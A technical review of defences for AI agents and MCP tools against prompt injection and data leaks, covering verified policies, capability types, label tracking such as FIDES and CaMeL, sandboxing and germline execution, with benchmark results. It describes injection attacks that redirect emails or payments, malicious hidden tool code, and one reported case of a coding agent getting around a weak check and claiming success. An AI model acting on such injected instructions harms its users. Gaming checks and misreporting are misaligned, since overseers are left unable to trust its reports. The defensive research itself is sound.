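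### Proving the policy that approves a call

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove something about the code that decides whether an agent may act. The user states a rule in ordinary language, such as that the agent must not email anyone outside the company. A language model writes a Python function p that allows or refuses an action, along with the conditions that p must satisfy. After resolving ambiguities and running tests, VeriGuard passes both to Nagini, a program verifier, which tries to prove

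{C_pre} p {C_post}.

C_pre and C_post are the conditions before and after p runs. If the proof fails, the language model uses the error to revise its work, up to a fixed number of attempts.

When the agent is about to act, a language model reads the agent's text and extracts the values that p needs, such as the list of recipients. The proof covers neither this extraction nor the tool itself. If an email has two recipients and the model extracts only one, p may correctly approve the incomplete list.

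Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four models on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. Without a defence, an average of between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, while none succeeded with VeriGuard.

VeriGuard stopped every attack, but the proof probably contributed little to that result. A simpler defence, which asked a language model whether an action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack. In a test that added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached 0% before the proof was added. VeriGuard's measured advantage was that it interfered less with legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler defence. The proof could still help with unusual inputs that the benchmark does not contain.

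In another test, on rules about what certain users may do on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check by hand whether the generated conditions express what the user meant.

Developers can also prove that a workflow's contracts fit together. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The system can detect, for example, a step that reads a field no earlier step produces. It assumes that the model fulfils the contract of every step it carries out, so the proof covers the plan but not its execution.

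### Types that keep secrets sealed

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes short programs in Scala 3, and a system called TACIT runs each program only if the compiler accepts it. The compiler checks each program after the model has written it, so there is no need to predict what the model will write.

The method relies on capabilities, values that give a program access to something, such as a file or the network. In most languages, a function's type lists only its inputs and outputs. With an experimental feature of Scala 3, it also lists the capabilities that the function may use. A function that turns text into text and uses no capabilities has the type `String -> String`. If it also writes to a file called `notes`, its type is `String ->{notes} String`.

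TACIT puts secret data in a sealed container called `Classified`. The agent's code can compute with the contents through an operation called `map`, but `map` accepts only functions that use no capabilities. If the title of the medical appointment were in a protected file, the code might look like this:

```
val title = readClassified("appointment.txt")

title.map(t => t.length)         // accepted
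title.map(t => notes.write(t))   // rejected: uses notes
```

The length of the title is also sealed. If the agent prints the length, the user sees the number, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. If a task requires understanding the text, the agent can send the sealed data to a separate, trusted model and get back a sealed answer.

This also prevents a leak that MCP-BiFlow would miss, in which a program sends a fixed message only if an account balance exceeds a threshold. The program can compare a sealed balance with the threshold inside `map`, but it cannot send anything from there. Outside `map`, the result is sealed, so the program cannot use it to decide whether to send the message. The program could still reveal something by taking longer when the balance is high, but Odersky and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such timing leaks.

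They tested agents on a software project that contained passwords and confidential documents. For each model and setting, 120 trials combined a legitimate task with a prompt injection, and 11 asked for secrets openly or under a pretext:

| Model | Leaks with ordinary text | Leaks with `Classified` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 131 | 0 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 of 131 | 0 of 131 |

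The agents completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the legitimate tasks when the secrets were sealed, compared with 83.3% and 88.3% when they were ordinary text.

Performance on other tasks varied. On simulated customer service, three models solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more tasks by writing Scala than by calling tools directly. On repairs to real software, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of tasks by writing Scala and 43.3% by calling tools directly. The largest loss was on office tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of them, while CaMeL, a system that tracks labels at run time, completed 81%.

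The guarantee depends on trusting the Scala compiler, the program that runs the compiled code, the local model that reads secrets, and TACIT's library, through which the agent reaches files and networks. The reusable part of the harness, including this library, is about 1,000 lines long. The library is supposed to confine an agent to a chosen folder, for example, but it does this by checking paths at run time, and the MCP project's filesystem server got this kind of check wrong.

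Library developers can also mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the compiler's restrictions and makes them responsible for its safety. If a developer connects an existing mail server to TACIT, the compiler checks the agent's code but not the server's. The compiler also doesn't check outside commands that the agent starts, so Odersky and colleagues recommend using a sandbox as well.

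### Few tools have proved code

Garby and colleagues come closer to covering the whole agent. They used Lean to prove a form of noninterference for the interpreter that runs an agent and calls its model, so the guarantee holds for every agent written in their language. Tools written in that language can check labels themselves, but the proof does not cover a Python handler on someone else's server.

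Published proofs about the code of agents' tools are rare, and none seems to show that an ordinary calendar or mail server neither leaks nor corrupts data. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, listed formal verification as an open research problem. One difficulty is that MCP mixes natural language with running code, which makes correct behaviour hard to specify.

The closest work is probably *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), which aims to prove that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. Such a proof, like any limit on permissions, would not control what a mail tool sends or to whom.

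A compression library called lean-zip shows what a proof about code can achieve. It is not an agent tool, but a backup tool could use it. Its developers proved in Lean that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

Compressing a file with lean-zip therefore cannot corrupt it, provided the software underneath works. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break the library, in which a Claude agent ran it more than 105 million times with generated inputs. The agent found no memory flaws in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on, and a way to make lean-zip stop responding properly. According to the conclusion quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the proofs covered neither problem, because the first was in software they assumed was correct and the second came from a missing specification.

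### Wrong specifications and unverified parts

A specification can allow a leak by omitting a single condition. If it requires only that `send_email` deliver each message to the address in the call, a handler that also sends a copy to a stranger satisfies it. The specification must also forbid delivery to anyone else.

Similar omissions have occurred in practice. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification. One encoder passed although it was correct for only one set of parameters, and a function for deriving keys passed with a transposition error. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. AI may make proofs take much less effort to write, but somebody still has to review the specification and confirm that the checks ran.

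It can also be unclear which code a proof covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. A developer who uses such a library in a tool needs to know which functions the proofs cover, because a flaw in the others can also leak data.

Proof checkers can have bugs that make them accept invalid proofs. In July 2026, somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean and an independent checker accepted it because of a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a Lean bug to get an invalid short proof of that theorem accepted. That bug affected all stable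 versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in a test version of 4.34.0.

An honest developer is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. The risk is greater if a host accepts a tool from an unknown author because it comes with a proof. In that case, the host should check the proof with a patched version of Lean, and a person should read the specification.

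## Tracking data labels while the agent runs

A proof can use only what its author knows before the agent starts. But whether an email leaks something often depends on facts known only during a run, such as who wrote the messages the agent has just read and who else received them. Run-time information-flow control therefore labels data as it arrives. Before each tool call, ordinary software outside the model checks the labels against rules and allows or blocks the call.

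A typical label pairs a level of trust with the set of people who may read the data. When items with trust levels t₁ and t₂ and sets of readers R₁ and R₂ mix in the model's context, the combined label is

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂),

where t₁ ⊔ t₂ is "trusted" only if both items are. Everything the model then writes gets the label of its context.

### A run with an untrusted email

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward another email to the attacker. Suppose the software enforces two rules:

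- Trust rule: the agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- Reader rule: data may go only to people whom its label lists as readers.

The run could then go like this:

| Step | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|
| The user makes the request | trusted, anyone may read |
| `read_emails` returns a colleague's email to the user and the manager | trusted, {user, colleague, manager} |
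| It also returns the attacker's email to the user | untrusted, {user} |
| The model calls `send_email` to forward the colleague's email to the attacker | unchanged, because the software refuses the call |

The call breaks both rules, so the attack fails even though the model tried to carry it out. Unfortunately, the summary for the manager also breaks both rules, because the context is now untrusted and only the user may read everything in it.

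### What label tracking can guarantee

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft first describe agents mathematically. The planner is the code that receives the latest message and chooses whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. A tool is a function that takes inputs and the stored data, such as mailboxes and calendars, and returns a result and the changed data. The result gets a label that combines the labels of the decision to call the tool, its inputs and any stored data it may read. Data that the tool may change gets the same label.

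They show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose an agent followed some sequence of steps in a run, and g(d) is the result of applying those same steps to stored data d. The property requires that if d and d′ look the same to an outside observer, g(d) and g(d′) must too.

Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference because it takes the agent's steps as given and ignores what the choice of those steps reveals. It therefore permits a leak in which the agent sends a fixed message only if an account balance is high, so that the message's arrival reveals the high balance. Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference would be too restrictive for agents because, roughly, an agent that had read anything secret could no longer make any call whose effects outsiders can see.

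The guarantee also depends on how the rules combine. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a June 2026 account of the company's practice, includes an example policy that allows a chat message if it satisfies either rule. The rationale for such policies is that if nothing untrusted influenced a message, the disclosure was probably intentional.

The calendar leak is a counterexample, because if the user created every event in the calendar, the context is trusted and a policy of this kind would let the agent email the medical details to Bob. Enforcing the reader rule on every email would prevent this. The same account from Microsoft also describes an agent that has read one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. A reply based on both may go only to Alex, so the agent cannot send Marco the sales figures from Priya's email without asking.

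### Hiding data from the model

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the context trusted by hiding data from the model. If a tool's result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use this name as an input to other tools, and FIDES fills in the contents when the call runs. In simplified form, the agent could now send the summary like this:

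```
emails  = read_emails(number=3)
summary = query_llm("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to=manager, text=summary)
```

`query_llm` passes the emails to a second, quarantined model that cannot call tools. Neither the emails nor the summary enters the main model's context, so that context stays trusted and the trust rule allows the call. The attacker can no longer choose the recipient but can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one. A stricter rule could also require the text to be trusted, but it would block every summary of outsiders' emails.

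Sometimes the main model needs information from the hidden data, for example when the user wants the agent to create a calendar event if an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and record in the label that the answer is a single bit. A rule can then allow this answer where it would block free text. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer, but can't use a single bit to pass instructions to the main model.

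### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests agents on 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. To measure security, it also plants prompt injections in the data the agent reads and checks whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. Costa and colleagues tested agents that used GPT-4o, and reviewed the apparent successes by hand:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
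|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 152 | 84% |
| Basic agent with rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, rules switched off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 50% |

The percentages are averages over the four kinds of software. The rules alone stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks the basic agent completed. Hiding data recovered some of those tasks. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with rules. Part of the remaining loss was intended. For example, many banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which an attacker could have written.

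The scores of zero required nearly ideal labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This tests the rules well, but not whether a developer who doesn't know the attacks would label the data correctly.

An agent can also follow the rules and still make a poor decision. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent changed it because one amount was large, without looking at the hidden descriptions. This broke no rule, because the agent had seen only trusted data.

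### CaMeL and RTBAS

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., March 2025) separates decisions from data more fully. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before the agent reads any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy function checks these records before each call. Untrusted text can change the value of a variable such as `summary`, but it cannot add a call to the program.

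An agent using FIDES can read a result and change its plan, but doing so makes the label stricter. CaMeL's program must cover every case when it is written, so the agent cannot simply read a to-do list and carry out whatever is on it. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that such designs have so far worked only with small, well-defined sets of actions. They are therefore reasonable for an agent with a fixed tool set, but less suitable for one that operates a whole computer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for computer use averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo.

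Before each step, *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, February 2025) estimates which parts of the conversation the model needs, either by asking another model or by measuring which parts influence the output. The step gets the combined label of those parts only. RTBAS then hides everything with a stricter label from the model, so a wrong estimate can make the agent less useful but cannot leak the hidden data.

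RTBAS stopped all the AgentDojo attacks that violated its policy. Without attacks, agents completed about 7% or 10% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, depending on the estimation method. The loss was much larger on the chat tasks, where agents completed only 22% or 33%, because many of these tasks involve reading a website and acting on its content. On the banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled the time and cost.

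These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left AgentDojo out of its tests partly because current frontier models resist the benchmark's attacks even without a defence.

### How much useful work the labels block

The main objection to label tracking is that it blocks harmless work, as it did with the calendar agent's emails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent may legitimately need to follow outside documentation or release selected private information. But with label tracking, an agent that has read one unfamiliar web page may be unable to act for the rest of its run.

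*Sightline* (2026) makes labels more precise by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call and dropping the labels of the others. In tests with a small open model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed an input that had influenced the call in 3.9% of runs. Each miss is a possible leak unless the system also hides the inputs whose labels it drops, as RTBAS does.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* replies that the usual comparison is unfair. Many real agents ask the user before each consequential action, whereas benchmarks let the unprotected agent act without asking and give the protected agent no chance to ask. The paper instead counts how many approvals an agent needs. It also presents Prudentia, a version of FIDES that knows the rules and plans around them. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, the results were:

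| Agent | Approvals needed for all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Asks only when a call breaks a rule | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES, asking when a call breaks a rule | 19 | 50% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59% |

Prudentia has to explain why it needs to see a hidden value before revealing it. It can also ask the user to vouch for data instead of approving each action. If a harmless but untrusted email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of answering ten questions.

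By this comparison, labels save the user work, but the comparison assumes that people approve the right actions. In Yan's experiment, they approved many that went beyond the task. People might pay more attention to each question if they were asked fewer, but the paper did not test this with real users.

The loss of completed tasks also seems to be shrinking. In *SPIDES* (October 2026), Zverev, Kim and colleagues tested label tracking on web-browsing agents with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They built 28 linked websites with 56 tasks and 56 attacks. They let the attacker choose the model's output whenever it read untrusted text, so the results did not depend on the model resisting the attack. No attack succeeded. Agents completed between 67% and 86% of the tasks, depending on the model. With two of the five models, protected agents completed more tasks than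 unprotected ones, partly because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages that made some models refuse to work.

SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, so a user whose agent completes twenty tasks a day would have to give about 37 approvals. The tests also assumed that the user never approves a harmful action.

Kravchenko and colleagues let the agent start a temporary copy of itself to read the untrusted page. The copy returns only fixed fields, such as a ticket number and one of several severity levels, and its context then disappears. If the policy accepts these fields as trusted, the original agent can continue with its old label. On 20 simulated office workflows, agents using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of runs with this feature and 56.5% without it, and no attack succeeded in either case.

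They also tested two configurations of FIDES on these workflows. Attacks succeeded in between 26% and 35% of runs because the rules they had given FIDES did not specify exact recipients or the required order of steps. The result provides little evidence about FIDES in general, but it illustrates that even perfect label tracking does not stop an attack that the rules allow.

### Labels in working software

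Label tracking has begun to appear in products. Microsoft announced FIDES as part of its Agent Framework in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) and describes the feature as experimental in its documentation. MCP messages can carry extra information, so a server can send labels with its results without disrupting hosts that ignore them.

GitHub's official MCP server now has an option to label data. According to Microsoft, it labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This can stop an attack in which a stranger posts an issue in a public repository to get an agent to copy private code there. But the labels are rough. If an employee pastes text from a website into a private repository, any prompt injection in that text is labeled as trusted.

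As of June 2026, GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, enforced the rules only for selected tools on that one server. Microsoft also published a gateway, a program that runs between the host and its servers, that can add labels for other servers. Someone has to write a label function and a policy for each tool, or choose a ready-made policy.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents a simpler gateway, SAMOS, which labels tools instead of data. Each tool has a high or low label for the secrecy of what it reads and another for the secrecy of where it writes. SAMOS also keeps a label for the whole session. In the GitHub attack, reading the public issue sets this session label to low, and SAMOS then blocks the attempt to read a private repository.

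Labelling 40 tools this way is far less work than labelling every email, but the labels are often too coarse. The GitHub tool that reads files works on both public and private repositories, so neither label is right. Ntousakis suggests splitting it into two tools or having it report the secrecy of each file, much as GitHub's server can now do. For the calendar agent, `list_events` would be labelled as reading high data and `send_email` as writing low data, so a rule against moving data from high to low would stop the agent from announcing its changes. Ntousakis tested SAMOS on the GitHub attack but did not measure how many ordinary tasks it blocks.

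### Who writes the labels

Some labels can come from the data itself. FIDES can treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although this misses anyone who received a forwarded copy. SPIDES relies on website operators to label their pages, because only they know which parts contain customers' reviews or private messages. For most MCP tools, the tool's developer or the company that runs the agent has to supply the labels.

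Language models can do much of the labeling. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) compared a model's labels with human ones on 80 tools and found close agreement. One exception was a tool for opening web pages. People rated it moderately sensitive because it could lead to phishing sites, while the model gave it a low rating.

Yan made a similar comparison on 538 MCP tools. The model agreed with people on the main action for 95.8% of the tools, but on the sensitivity of the data for only 85.7%. At that rate, about three tools in a set of 20 would get a different sensitivity label from the one people chose, so reviewing the labels by hand is worthwhile and not much work. Both the people and the model judged only names, descriptions and input formats, so either could have given a reasonable label to a tool that secretly copied its input to a third party.

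A label that is too strict blocks useful calls or causes unnecessary questions, and users will probably complain. A label that is too loose causes no visible problem, because the rule allows the leak. RTBAS missed a possible prompt injection in AgentDojo this way, because the text was in something the user had written, which counted as trusted. In SPIDES, if a user forgets to list a bank's website as trusted, the account details on it count as public. If the user lists an attacker's website by mistake, the attacker can mark any text there as trusted.

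Systems also differ in how they treat unlabeled data. RTBAS assumes that it is public and trusted, which is convenient, but a forgotten label can then cause a leak. APPA marks unlabeled data as unknown and refuses sensitive calls that depend on it, unless an approved procedure can assign a label. Refusing is the better default for a developer who wants to rule out leaks.

### What the labels assume about the tools

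The label of a result has to reflect what the tool fetched as well as what the agent gave it. The input to `list_events` may be just a date, which is neither secret nor suspicious, but the output may include a medical appointment. *SPA* (2026) therefore gives each tool an output label of its own:

label of the result = label of the inputs ⊔ output label of the tool.

Checking the context before a call can miss a leak if one tool both reads and sends data. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. The agent has seen nothing secret before the call, so the check would pass. APPA instead adds the tool's declared output label to the context's label before checking, which catches the leak only if the declaration mentions the ledger.

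Tools can also remove labels by accident. Zhong, Chen and colleagues describe one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. If an agent sends private data to its own user and then reads the message back, the data is now labeled public. The customer service agent's notes could lose their labels in the same way, unless each label stays with its note from Monday to Friday.

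Costa and colleagues' formal model can handle such cases because it also labels stored data, but somebody must correctly declare what each tool may read and change. Aun and colleagues point out that, in practice, FIDES and CaMeL label a reply mainly by the tool and the current call's inputs, so the label is wrong if the tool secretly keeps data from earlier calls.

FIDES, CaMeL, Prudentia and SAMOS all assume that tools do only what they are supposed to do. These systems can check that the agent called `send_email` with the manager's address and a permitted text, but if the handler also sends a copy to a stranger, as postmark-mcp did, that happens after the check.

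## Isolating tools whose code is not trusted

Label tracking relies on trustworthy handlers, but inspecting the code may not expose an untrustworthy one. Aun and colleagues wrote 52 signed tool releases that worked as advertised but contained hidden code designed to leak data. Once the code was obfuscated, a static scan flagged only one of the 52. A short trial with decoy data flagged 28.

A host can instead treat every tool as potentially hostile and limit what it can reach and which data it receives.

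### Limiting what a server can reach

Errico and colleagues warn that an untrusted local server can manipulate the agent and compromise the user's machine. Confinement mainly protects the machine. The operating system restricts the server to certain files, programs and network destinations, whatever its code contains.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, adapted Android's permission system to MCP servers. It works as follows:

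1. The server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network.
2. At launch, the user narrows each capability to something specific, such as one folder or one web address.
3. AgentBound starts the server in a container that holds only the approved folders and settings, with a firewall that blocks all other destinations.

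Suppose an agent writes documentation for a software project, using one server for files and another for web pages. An attacker changes a tool's description to instruct the model to empty every file it reads and send the contents to the attacker's website. Even if the model follows these instructions, both actions fail because the file server is only allowed to read the project's code and the web server is only allowed to contact the documentation site.

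These limits depend on accurate manifests. Bühler and colleagues had language models draft manifests for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 of them to check the results. They report an accuracy of 80.9%, but this seems to rest on only 21 replies, 17 accepting the manifest and four rejecting it. Even if the developers who replied were typical, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%.

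Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The automatic manifests matched these completely for 28 of the servers. They agreed on 787 of the 816 individual entries, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy because most entries only record that a server does not need something, such as Bluetooth. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the automatic manifest had left out a capability, which is more likely to break a tool than to expose data.

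### What AgentBound stopped

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped all the attacks on eight servers, some on one, and none on the other five. One of the servers it stopped offered Google Maps searches but secretly replaced Google's address with another, and the firewall blocked the connection.

One attack that got through used a tool for telling the time. Its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another tool. The payment tool then contacted its usual service but gave the wrong recipient, which broke none of AgentBound's rules.

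AgentBound's protection adds little delay. Servers took roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start, and each operation after that took less than a millisecond longer. However, AgentBound installs the server's package inside the container before applying the network limits, so code that runs during installation may briefly have open network access.

### Limits that change with each call

Fixed limits can be too strict for one request and too loose for another. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, put Anthropic's sandbox around a server for programmers and tried three scenarios. The sandbox blocked a settings file change that the user had requested. It also let a tool report its usage to an outside service while the user was working on confidential code, and let the agent publish a file containing a secret key. Cutting off the network would have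 prevented both leaks, but it would also have stopped the agent from publishing anything.

In their own system, the host sends a set of limits with every call. The tool's developer wraps each file or network operation in a small sandbox that applies those limits, and static analysis checks that no operation escapes the sandboxes. In a small test, the system allowed the wanted actions and blocked the unwanted ones in all three scenarios. The researchers assumed that something else would supply the right policy for each request. The system also requires a developer who is willing to change the tool's code.

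Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, released in May 2026, enforces its policy from outside the tool. It uses eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel, to check whether a tool may open a file, start a program or connect to a destination. It can also reapply the policy for each call. Aun and colleagues tested all seven of its configurations, with three trials of each:

| What the tool's hidden code does | Three configurations without eBPF | Four configurations with eBPF |
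|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an honest tool) | no leak | no leak |
| Sends data to a destination that is not on the list | leak in every trial | no leak |
| Adds data from earlier calls to a permitted request | leak in every trial | leak in every trial |
| Adds files that the server may read but the call does not need | leak in every trial | leak in every trial |

MCPGuard correctly controlled where the tool could connect, but it does not guarantee control over which data the tool sends there.

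### Forbidden data in a permitted request

The case in the third row of the table can happen as follows. A company's agent uses a tool that sends scanned documents to an outside service, which returns their text. The service has the clearance {finance}. In one call, the tool handles a salary sheet labelled {hr}, which should not go to the service. In a later call, the agent asks the tool to send an invoice labelled {finance}, and the tool also sends the salary sheet, which it has kept in memory.

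The salary sheet has gone to a service that was not cleared to receive it, even though the publisher's signature is valid, the destination is permitted, and a label based on the current call would contain only {finance}.

Restarting the tool before every call would erase its memory and prevent this leak. It would not help if a single call needs both documents, for example to read the invoice and compare it with the salary sheet. The agent is allowed to see both, but the service is allowed to see only the invoice. Because the tool holds both during the call, hidden code could put data from the salary sheet into the request to the service.

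*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found a similar limit in permissions granted for single calls. These permissions can restrict where a call sends data, but they do not detect a secret in the ordinary inputs sent to a permitted destination. Searching outgoing requests for secrets is also unreliable, because hidden code can encode the secrets.

### Starting from a process without data

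Aun and colleagues' solution is to ensure that the process that contacts the service has never held the salary sheet. They call this germline execution, after the biologist August Weismann's theory of heredity, because nothing that a running copy of the tool acquires gets back to the process from which later copies start. A trusted program called the broker manages the copies:

1. When the user installs the tool, the host starts it in a confined process. The tool loads its code and runs its start-up routines there, but this process never receives user data.
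2. When the model calls the tool, the broker lists the possible recipients. These are the destinations that the tool's manifest declares for that function and whoever gets the return value, usually the agent.
3. The broker groups recipients that may see the same items, and separates destinations with different clearances. It uses only the labels and clearances, not the contents of the items.
4. The broker makes one copy of the clean process for each group. Each copy receives the contents of the items that its group may see. Any other item arrives as a name with nothing in it.
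5. The copies have no network access, so they must pass their requests to the broker. It delivers a request only if it comes from the copy that serves that destination.
6. The broker destroys each copy when it finishes.

Some tools need to keep data between calls, such as a login session. They can store it with the broker, which keeps a separate slot for each clearance and gives every entry the labels of everything the copy that wrote it had seen. A later copy can read only the slot for its own clearance. If the note tool used these slots, the customer service agent's notes could keep their labels from Monday to Friday.

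### The invoice and the salary sheet

If a single call needs both documents, there are two recipients with different clearances, so the broker makes two copies:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | text-reading service | agent |
| Clearance | {finance} | {finance, hr} |
| Contents received | invoice | invoice and salary sheet |
| Request to the service | delivered | compared with copy 1's, but not delivered |
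| Return value | discarded | goes to the agent, labelled {finance, hr} |

Copy 1 runs first and sends the invoice to the service. If its hidden code looks for the salary sheet, it finds only an empty item.

Copy 2 then runs with both documents and prepares its own request to the service. If this matches the request from copy 1, the broker gives copy 2 the reply the service already sent, so the tool can finish its work without sending anything twice. If hidden code has added the salary sheet to the request, the requests differ, and copy 2 gets a placeholder instead of the reply.

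When the two calls are separate, the call that sends the invoice needs only one copy. That copy starts from the clean process and gets the slot for {finance}, neither of which ever contained the salary sheet.

The broker needs to create a copy for every declared destination in advance, even though the tool may not contact all of them. If it waited to create copy 1 until copy 2 tried to contact the service, hidden code in copy 2 could decide whether to contact the service based on the salary sheet, and the arrival of a request would reveal one bit of the sheet. Aun and colleagues tested both methods with a 64-bit secret spread over 64 calls. The service recovered all 64 bits when the broker waited, and none when it always created the copies in advance.

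Comparing the requests can also provide evidence against a tool. A mismatch does not prove misconduct, because an honest tool might, for example, keep a different call counter in each slot. The broker therefore gives all copies the same clock reading and random seed, and can later replay the call to find the cause. In the main tests, tools with hidden code caused 12 mismatches and honest tools caused none. The 12 came from four releases, and replays showed that three of those releases had used forbidden data. If a call needs only one copy, there is nothing to compare, so the broker can prevent a leak without anyone learning that the tool attempted it.

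### What the theorem guarantees

Aun and colleagues prove that the requests delivered to a destination d satisfy

requests(d) = F(m, X_d, S_d, t, R_d).

Here m is the public information about the call, X_d is the contents of the items that d may see, and S_d is the data stored in the slot of the copy that serves d. t is the clock reading and random seed, and R_d is the replies that this copy may receive. The function F depends on the tool's code, which can be anything.

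F does not take the salary sheet as an input, so this is noninterference with the service as the observer. It holds even if the tool's author is malicious. If the tool uses randomness that the broker does not control, the requests may vary, but their probabilities still do not depend on the salary sheet.

Only copy 1 can reach the service. It starts from a process without user data, and the broker gives it only data that the service may see, so its requests cannot depend on data that the service may not see. The same proof extends to a whole session, because a tool can carry data from one call to the next only through the slots.

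The theorem has five assumptions:

| Assumption | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| Each copy can communicate only with the broker | a flaw in the kernel lets one copy reach another |
| The clean process contains no user data | the tool may read a private file while starting |
| The kernel, the broker and the labels are correct | somebody labels the salary sheet {finance} |
| Information about the call is public | the salary sheet's file name includes a salary |
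| A destination's replies contain nothing beyond its clearance | the service returns HR data that it got elsewhere |

The fourth assumption concerns public information, which includes the call's ordinary inputs and the names of all items. Every copy receives these. If the calendar agent passed the text of an email to `send_email` as an ordinary input, the broker would treat any medical details in it as public. To prevent this, the host would first have to turn the text into a labelled item, and FIDES could supply the label.

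The broker checks the second assumption before making each copy. It refuses a tool if the clean process has more than one thread, an unexpected open file or connection, or memory shared with other processes. In tests, it refused tools that had opened such channels while starting.

As with the Alloy model of the calendar agent, the proof is about a mathematical model. The prototype's core is 999 lines of Python, and the researchers tested that it behaves like the model but did not prove it.

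### Testing the prototype

The 52 releases with hidden code were updates to five servers, for documents, databases, web pages, code checking and email. The researchers put a random marker in each protected item and recorded everything that reached the test destinations. They counted a leak if a marker reached a destination not cleared for it, even if the tool had encoded the marker in one of several common ways. They ran 51 attack cases three times each under six kinds of protection:

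| Protection | Runs with a leak, of 153 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 | 74.5% |
| Signature check and labels on replies | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, plus confinement | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, plus a new process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with one copy that receives everything | 9 | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

In six of the 114 runs, the agent itself forwarded the protected data, and the tool leaked nothing. The fifth row shows an ablation, in which one component of the system was removed. This version leaked nine times, which shows that starting from a clean process is not enough if a copy receives items that some of its recipients may not see.

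In another test, a language model wrote 91 working variants of a malicious note-reading tool. A list of permitted destinations stopped the 71 that sent data to an attacker's computer, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted destination. Germline execution stopped all 91. In a third test, a model chose the tool calls for seven document tasks. It completed all seven under germline execution, and no marker leaked. The tool that kept data from earlier calls leaked two markers in every repetition under each of the other protections tested.

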